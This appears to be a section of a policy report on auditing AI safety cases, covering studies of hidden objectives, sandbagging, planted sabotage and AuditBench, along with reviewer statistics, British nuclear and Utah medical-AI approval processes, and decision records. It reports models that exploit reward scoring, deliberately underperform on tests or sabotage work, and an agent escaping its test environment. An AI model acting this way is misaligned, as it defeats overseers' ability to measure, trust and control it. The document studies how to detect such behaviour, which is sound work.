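In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the scoring system that rewards models during training. Four teams then examined the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model queries, did not. This is weak evidence that auditors need more access than customers have, because a single team might have failed through bad luck or lack of skill.

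Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes giving the same model to AI agents many times. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in other models, though a person had to read the transcripts. Anthropic had used the original test while developing the first agent, so that agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

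AISI's experiment measured how often auditors accuse a harmless model, which the results above do not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three performed normally but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart. It identified one of the underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

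The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. Retraining on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it also improved some of the harmless ones, so it was better at revealing what a model could do than at identifying which models had been deliberately underperforming. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get.

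Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a detection rate. The test was also deliberately hard, because the people who prepared the models were trying to defeat the auditors. It best represents auditing a dishonest developer, and a model that accidentally learned to underperform might be easier to catch.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier test that Anthropic ran on its own audit procedure. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. This is encouraging, but catching three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, since an audit with that rate would still catch all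 three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The automated agent alone would have found only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always identified the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A regulator that receives only averages could miss similar evidence, so it should also ask the developer for the worst-scoring transcripts.

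Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of results in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours and had an AI agent examine each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. The most useful extra tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less, partly because the agent often failed to follow up the clues they produced.

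Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. To interpret an auditing method's detection rate, a regulator therefore needs to know what kind of model it was measured on.

These figures are probably too high in one respect, because the agent could offer ten guesses and knew that every model had a planted behaviour, while a real auditor does not know whether there is anything to find. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

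Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure false alarms on clean models, which can be common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (October 2026), a blind AI auditor often accused clean models under some prompts. One of the paper's prompts told the auditor to commit to the likeliest hidden behaviour even if the evidence was weak. A newer method retrains a limited number of a model's internal values to bring out hidden behaviour, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does not establish how often the method misses a flaw or raises a false alarm.

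### Estimating the defects nobody found

If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many defects they both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects in a safety case and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12 defects. If the second reviewer finds about half of all defects, then their list of 10 implies a total of about 20:

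*N* ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about 4 remain unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and its 95% range is 0 to about 9.

The method works only if the reviewers don't share their findings before handing in their lists. Suppose they talk first, and the second reviewer adds three defects from the first reviewer's list. The second list now has 13 defects, 9 of them shared, and the estimated total falls to (12 × 13) / 9 ≈ 17. The reviewers have still found the same 16 defects between them, but the estimate of what remains has dropped from 4 to about 1, so the review looks more complete.

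The estimate is also too low when some defects are much easier to find than others. Suppose the six shared defects were all obvious, such as a missing definition, while the first reviewer found six subtle defects and the second found four, with none in common. With no overlap among the subtle defects, the reviewers' lists set no upper limit on how many remain, and those may be the ones that matter most. Reviewers with different specialisms can make the estimate too high, because their lists overlap little even when together they have found nearly every defect.

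A regulator could include the developer by asking it to submit its own list of defeaters under seal while outside reviewers write theirs. This calculation isn't possible for the DeepMind review because the reviewers had already read the developer's list.

### Measuring reviewers with planted flaws

Planted flaws let a regulator directly measure what its reviewers miss. Suppose a team finds 14 of 20 flaws planted in a set of safety cases and raises no false alarms on some sound cases. The team then reviews a real safety case and finds no serious flaw.

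If the regulator thought beforehand that the case was equally likely to have a serious flaw or not, and the team misses 30% of such flaws, the chance that one remains is:

P(flaw | pass) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23

The review has reduced the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 23%, which is useful but far from enough to approve a system that could cause a catastrophe. Twenty flaws also give only a rough estimate of the team's detection rate. The true rate could be from about 46% to 88%, so the remaining chance of a flaw could be between 11% and 35%.

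False alarms matter even when the team passes the real case. If the team had rejected half of the sound cases, a sound case would have a 50% chance of passing, and the chance of a flaw after a pass would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%.

The most doubtful assumption is that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour may leave traces that make the behaviour easier to detect. If the team finds real flaws only half as often as planted ones, its detection rate for real flaws is 35%, and a pass leaves a 39% chance of a serious flaw. A regulator can reduce this problem by planting copies of flaws that reviewers have found in real safety cases, such as a missing argument linking a test to the claim it supports.

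Reviewers must not know which cases are tests, or they may work harder on those. The five fingerprint experts had agreed to take part, but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, they did not know when test prints would arrive, or whether any would. AI reviewers could give the same general consent. Putting 20 flaws in one safety case would give the test away, so the regulator would need to spread them over altered copies of older cases. If the regulator plants a flaw in a live case, someone outside the review must keep a record of it and correct the document before anyone uses it to make a decision.

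### Few developers, missing context and lost time

Reviewers who know the field could probably identify the developer of a complete safety case even with the company's name removed. There are so few frontier developers that the tests or safety policy would often give it away. Removing the name might do harm if it led everyone to believe that reputation no longer had any influence. Anonymity is more realistic for small pieces of evidence, such as a transcript or a single step in an argument. The other forms of blinding work equally well however few developers there are.

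A reviewer also needs context to judge risk, such as where a model will run and who will oversee it. Hiding this information, which the DeepMind reviewers lacked, would make a review worse. Forensic scientists have debated a similar question for years. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the view that more context makes examiners more accurate, and counters it with an analysis by Bill Thompson. He calculated that irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes examiners more willing to declare a match.

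A regulator has to decide which context is relevant to the reviewers' task. Reviewers need to know which tools a model can use and how the developer monitors it, but not the planned release date or what a senior colleague thinks of the developer. The developer's past record is harder to classify, because it helps the regulator judge whether to trust an unverified statement but could also bias the grading of a test. The reviewers could grade the test without seeing the record, and whoever makes the final decision could then consider it. A separate official who knows the developer's name could check the reviewers for conflicts of interest.

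Some forms of blinding take much more time than others. Reviewers need only a few minutes to write down a grade before they read the developer's. Blinding may not make reviewers harder to recruit. When a Finnish medical journal began hiding authors' names, 66% of its invitations led to a completed review, compared with 67% before, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*. Independent duplicate reviews take much more work, since a second team like Barrett's would add another four person-months. A regulator with few staff could have every reviewer record early grades and work from unlabelled transcripts, and add a second team only when a model could cause severe harm.

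## From findings to a decision

Once reviewers have submitted their grades and defeaters, the regulator has to decide what happens to the model. The evidence is nearly always incomplete, so the decision depends on how serious a mistake would be and on what the regulator could learn by waiting.

### Five possible outcomes

The table sets out the main options and what the European Commission can do about each.

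| Outcome | When it makes sense on incomplete evidence | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The remaining doubts could not change the decision, or any harm would be small and easy to undo | Take no action, since the AI Act has no approval stage |
| Ask for more | The developer could soon obtain a result that would change the decision | Request information or access to the model |
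| Accept with conditions | The conditions reduce the harm or produce the missing evidence, and someone can check them | Make the developer's own commitments binding under Article 93 |
| Restrict | One use, or one group of users, accounts for most of the risk | Request limits on the model's availability in the EU |
| Refuse | The harm could be severe and permanent, and the developer has not answered a defeater that bears on it | Request withdrawal or recall, usually after release |

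Asking for more evidence can become a way of avoiding a decision. Suppose a regulator needs 95% confidence that a model is safe and could ask for a test with a likelihood ratio of 3. If it is already 90% confident, a pass would raise its confidence to 96%, so the test is worth requesting. If it is only 50% confident, a pass would raise its confidence to just 75%, so it should refuse, impose conditions or ask for much stronger evidence.

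Conditions on an approval help because they change how confident the regulator needs to be that the model is safe. If approving an unsafe model would do 19 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, the regulator needs 95% confidence to approve it. Suppose that limiting the model to a few supervised users would cut the possible harm by 90% and the benefit by half. The threshold then falls to 1.9 / (1.9 + 0.5), or about 79%. A condition that neither reduces the harm nor produces evidence, such as a promise to "continue monitoring", leaves the threshold at 95%.

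### How Britain assesses a reactor design

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain, has a well-developed procedure for turning findings into decisions. In a Generic Design Assessment, it examines a reactor design separately from any application to build it at a particular site. The process is voluntary, and the designer pays ONR's costs. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) divides it into three steps:

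1. Initiation, about 12 months. ONR and the designer agree the scope. The designer compares its documents with British requirements and plans how to fill the gaps.
2. Fundamental assessment, about 12 months. ONR looks for "showstoppers" that could rule the design out.
3. Detailed assessment, about 24 months. ONR samples the evidence, typically across 22 technical topics, and may run its own analysis of selected parts.

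ONR grades the questions it raises during an assessment. A regulatory query is a request for clarification and doesn't necessarily imply a fault. A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that the designer must do new work to resolve. A regulatory issue identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent approval. If the designer answers a query badly, ONR can turn it into an observation or an issue.

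To close an observation or an issue, the designer first submits a resolution plan, which sets out the work, how long it will take and which documents will change. ONR publishes the finding and the plan, and later confirms when the designer has resolved the matter. In September 2020, for example, ONR sent the designers of the UK HPR1000 reactor *Selected Spent Fuel Interim Storage Technology ALARP Demonstration* (2020), an observation about whether their method of storing used fuel kept risks as low as reasonably practicable. They had three weeks to acknowledge it and just over five weeks to agree a plan.

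After the detailed step, ONR can issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation, an interim confirmation or neither. An interim confirmation means ONR considers the design capable of being safe but has found significant problems that the designer can resolve. ONR grants one only if the designer has a credible plan for each problem, and nobody may start safety-related construction until they are all resolved. Matters that depend on the site or the operator become "assessment findings", which the future operator must address.

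Even full confirmation does not permit anyone to build. ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024) describes later hold points before construction, before commissioning and before operation. At each one, the operator must wait until ONR has assessed a further safety report.

An AI regulator could adopt ONR's grading of questions almost unchanged. METR's severity grades indicate how much a flaw matters, while ONR's also determine what the developer has to do next. In DeepMind's scheming safety case, the unspecified "deployment Y" would have been a query, the narrow awareness tests an observation, and the unsupported premise about human oversight an issue.

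### Four years of review, a few months between models

The three steps take about 48 months in total. According to its project report, ONR expected its assessment of a small Rolls-Royce reactor to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. The American AP1000 design entered the process in 2007 and completed it in 2017, with a pause of several years in between.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and two successors by the end of September. At that rate, it would release about 19 more models during one 48-month assessment. An AI regulator therefore can't copy the nuclear timetable, but three features of the nuclear process could save it time.

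Early rejection takes the least work. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) will not start an assessment unless it expects the result to be "meaningful". It would turn away a design that omitted safety systems it needed to see, and it would not assess a novel control system without the reactor around it. Before each step, the designer reviews its own readiness, and ONR then decides whether to go on. An AI regulator could spend a few days checking that a safety case names the model version, the deployment, the harm threshold and the date or event at which the case expires. If anything were missing, the regulator would return the case and record the model as "not assessed", because an incomplete case is not evidence that a model is dangerous.

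Early rejection puts pressure on a developer only if the developer needs acceptance to proceed. In the EU, where a company can release a model without approval, returning a safety case would have little effect unless the Commission also requested the missing information and set a deadline.

Continuous review saves time by concentrating on what has changed. When an operator proposes to build a reactor, ONR does not reassess the parts of the design it has already accepted unless a later change affects them. ONR can also draw on foreign reviews. In September 2026 the British government asked regulators to begin assessing the Xe-100, an American reactor. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports that the designer, X-energy, hopes to reuse documents that the US regulator has reviewed. The assessment should still take about three years.

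Reviewers of AI could likewise carry over their findings on a company's security, monitoring and management from one model to the next, and retest what the new model can do. But many small changes could add up to a system nobody has assessed as a whole. Working with a company for a long time can also weaken reviewers' independence. ONR avoids assessing designs so immature that it would become part of the design process and end up judging its own suggestions.

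Review could also begin before training. ONR, the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales offer designers "early engagement" before the formal assessment. ONR gets involved early because designers can change a plant more easily on paper than after construction begins. Similarly, an AI developer can change its training data, rewards and containment before paying for the training run. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company planned to release them.

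Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a review at this stage would have to judge how the developer plans to contain the model, when it plans to run tests and what result would make it stop. The regulator could then set hold points during training, before internal use and before release. OpenAI's internal reviews resemble this, but its own executives make the decisions. In the EU, the exemption for research may prevent the Commission from requiring anything similar.

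### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah uses staged approval for medical AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a state rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, but only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company needs this waiver to run its pilot, so the state can stop the pilot by cancelling the waiver.

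In October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review, and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the details. In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription for 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions to 500 patients without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample.

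ASCO AI in Oncology adds that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The pilot accepts only adults, excludes severe acne and offers no oral drugs, and the AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments. These limits may protect patients more than the stages do, because they keep the worst plausible error fairly small.

Suppose a physician approves the first 100 prescriptions without correcting any. The AI's error rate is then probably below 3%, by the zero-failure bound. The table shows how often an AI with a given error rate would receive no corrections by chance, assuming physicians notice every error.

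| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A hundred cases without an error would show that an AI doesn't often prescribe badly, but they would show almost nothing about rare errors. That evidence may be enough for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using. A developer could not use the same argument for a model whose rare errors might kill people.

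A perfect record would also be slightly suspicious. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If the true figure were 96%, physicians would disagree with about four recommendations in 100, and they would agree with all 100 less than 2% of the time. A perfect record might mean that the AI had improved, that the cases were easy, or that physicians were approving recommendations without scrutinizing them. Utah could check by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

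A physician's approval does not show that the treatment worked. If the AI failed to ask about an allergy, the physician reading its notes might miss the allergy too. The absence of patient harm in the first stage is evidence about the AI and the physician together, but in the second stage the AI acts before anyone checks.

Other Utah pilots use larger numbers. For Doctronic's prescription renewals, physicians check 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. To pass, a third company, Legion, needs clinicians to agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and then in 99% of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

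Legion's first pass mark allows four disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time. It would almost certainly fail the second pass mark, but by then up to 1,000 patients could have received prescriptions that nobody had checked beforehand. Still, a pass mark fixed in advance is better than a patient count alone, which would end a stage after 100 patients regardless of what the physicians had found.

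The right pass mark also depends on how often clinicians agree with one another. The State of Utah reported that, in early data from the Doctronic pilot, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If two physicians agree on only 95% of cases, an AI can reach 98% agreement with them only by being more predictable than they are, or because they defer to it. The pilot has already led the state to remove one drug from the Doctronic list and begin an independent evaluation.

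Even if Nolla's system passed every stage, it would meet only Utah's requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices get some future changes approved along with the original product, then make those changes without a new application. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) thinks such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

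A frontier developer could use such a plan for a safeguard it updates often, such as a filter that blocks hacking requests and is retrained every month. The plan would identify the filter and require each new version to block at least as many attacks as the last, measured on a private collection set aside for testing. If a new version failed, the developer would go back to the old one. The regulator would review the plan once instead of reviewing twelve new versions a year.

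This works only for changes whose effects the developer can predict and test. A new training run can produce abilities that nobody listed. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was much better than its predecessor at breaking into software. A new base model should therefore need a new safety case, even if its name or purpose is similar to the previous model's.

### When to reopen a case

The EU's Code of Practice has rules for changes that nobody planned. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text, a Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would fail. The company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that justification. The Code's examples include:

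- one of the stated conditions has occurred;
- the model has gained abilities, tools or computing power;
- people are using it in a materially different way;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new findings suggest that the original tests were misleading.

If the company changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will reach the market within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

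OpenAI's recent releases have come less than six months apart, so the events on the list probably matter more than the calendar. But the company itself decides whether its justification has been undermined. A regulator could reduce this discretion by asking for measurable conditions, such as "the monitor catches fewer than 90% of planted sabotage attempts", instead of debatable ones, such as "the model's abilities improve materially". DeepMind's scheming case had no such measurable condition.

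Near misses deserve particular attention because they reveal a fault before it does serious damage. When OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment in July 2026, any company that tested similar agents had a reason to recheck its containment. The regulator should also agree with the developer in advance what happens while a safety case is under review again. Switching off internet access for a week is easier to accept than withdrawing the product, so a developer that expects the milder measure has less reason to delay reporting a problem.

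### Months without an incident

Developers will cite trouble-free use as evidence that a model is safe, and METR relied on it when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6. Its strength depends on how many incidents somebody would have noticed. If a model causes harm at rate *r* per use, and monitoring catches a fraction *d* of the incidents, the chance of a clean record after *N* uses is roughly

e^(−*N r d*)

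Suppose a dangerous model causes one incident per million uses, a safe model causes none, and the public has used the model under review ten million times. If monitoring catches half of all incidents, a dangerous model would have no recorded incidents only 0.7% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is about 150. If monitoring catches 1%, a dangerous model would have no recorded incidents 90% of the time, and the ratio is only 1.1.

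A developer that looks less carefully for misuse will have a cleaner record. Before giving the record any weight, a regulator should ask for the detection rate, which testers can measure by planting known misuse in live traffic and counting how much of it the monitors flag.

Even good monitoring can't reveal harm that the model has had no opportunity to cause. A model that would cause harm only when a rare opportunity arose would behave well until then, and the Nimrod aircraft flew for decades before the fire in 2006. Regulators can reasonably treat months of use as strong evidence against frequent, visible harms from the same version in the same setting. They should give that record much less weight when they assess a successor, a new use or the risk of a rare catastrophe. The record also exists only after release, so a regulator that relied on it for a first approval would be testing the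 model on the public.

### What the decision record should contain

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) is a useful model for a decision record. It covers a plan to build four Xe-100 reactors in Texas. The staff state that they relied on information submitted through September 2026, list their findings, and explain why they accept the application's departures from official guidance. An independent advisory committee reported separately. The staff then recommend a decision to the commissioners, who make the final one.

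An AI regulator's record could be much shorter. The entries below are for an invented coding model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and scope | Accept version 3 for internal use without internet access until 1 June |
| Evidence relied on | 3,000 varied test runs by outside testers, with no sabotage |
| Evidence discounted | 20,000 runs of one task by the developer, because they show little about other tasks |
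| Unresolved defeaters | The model mentions being tested in 30% of runs; the lack of internet access limits the harm if it behaves differently in use |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers would refuse, because the monitor missed 40% of planted sabotage |
| Redactions | Two paragraphs on how the monitor works, withheld for security |
| Reasons to reopen | The monitor misses more than 40%, or the developer adds internet access |

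The entry for discounted evidence guards against bias by showing readers whether the regulator rejected tests for their methods or for their results. It should include any reason reviewers recorded before they knew the outcome. The record also needs to identify the exact documents assessed. ONR requires designers to keep a master list of current versions and sets a cut-off date for new material at each step, so that everyone can tell which argument it assessed.

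The wording of the conclusion should reflect how much of the assessment is complete. Halfway through the assessment, ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* reported no "fundamental safety shortfalls" so far, subject to further evidence, which makes clear that it was not declaring the reactor safe.

Utah's handling of the Doctronic pilot shows why dissent belongs in the record. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the advisory Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It adds that the state receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot.

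The state published both letters, so anyone can compare them. Its answer is convincing for the first stage. But the board objected to an AI authorising renewals without enough clinical oversight, and that objection applies only once physicians stop checking each renewal beforehand. The state should therefore use data from the first stage to answer the objection again before it allows the second.

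ONR publishes its assessments with commercial and security information removed, and designers must explain why they want material protected. AI developers should also give reasons for redactions, and someone outside the developer should read each redacted passage and state whether the decision depends on it, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report. If a main conclusion rests on hidden evidence, the public record should identify that conclusion so readers know which part of the decision they cannot check.
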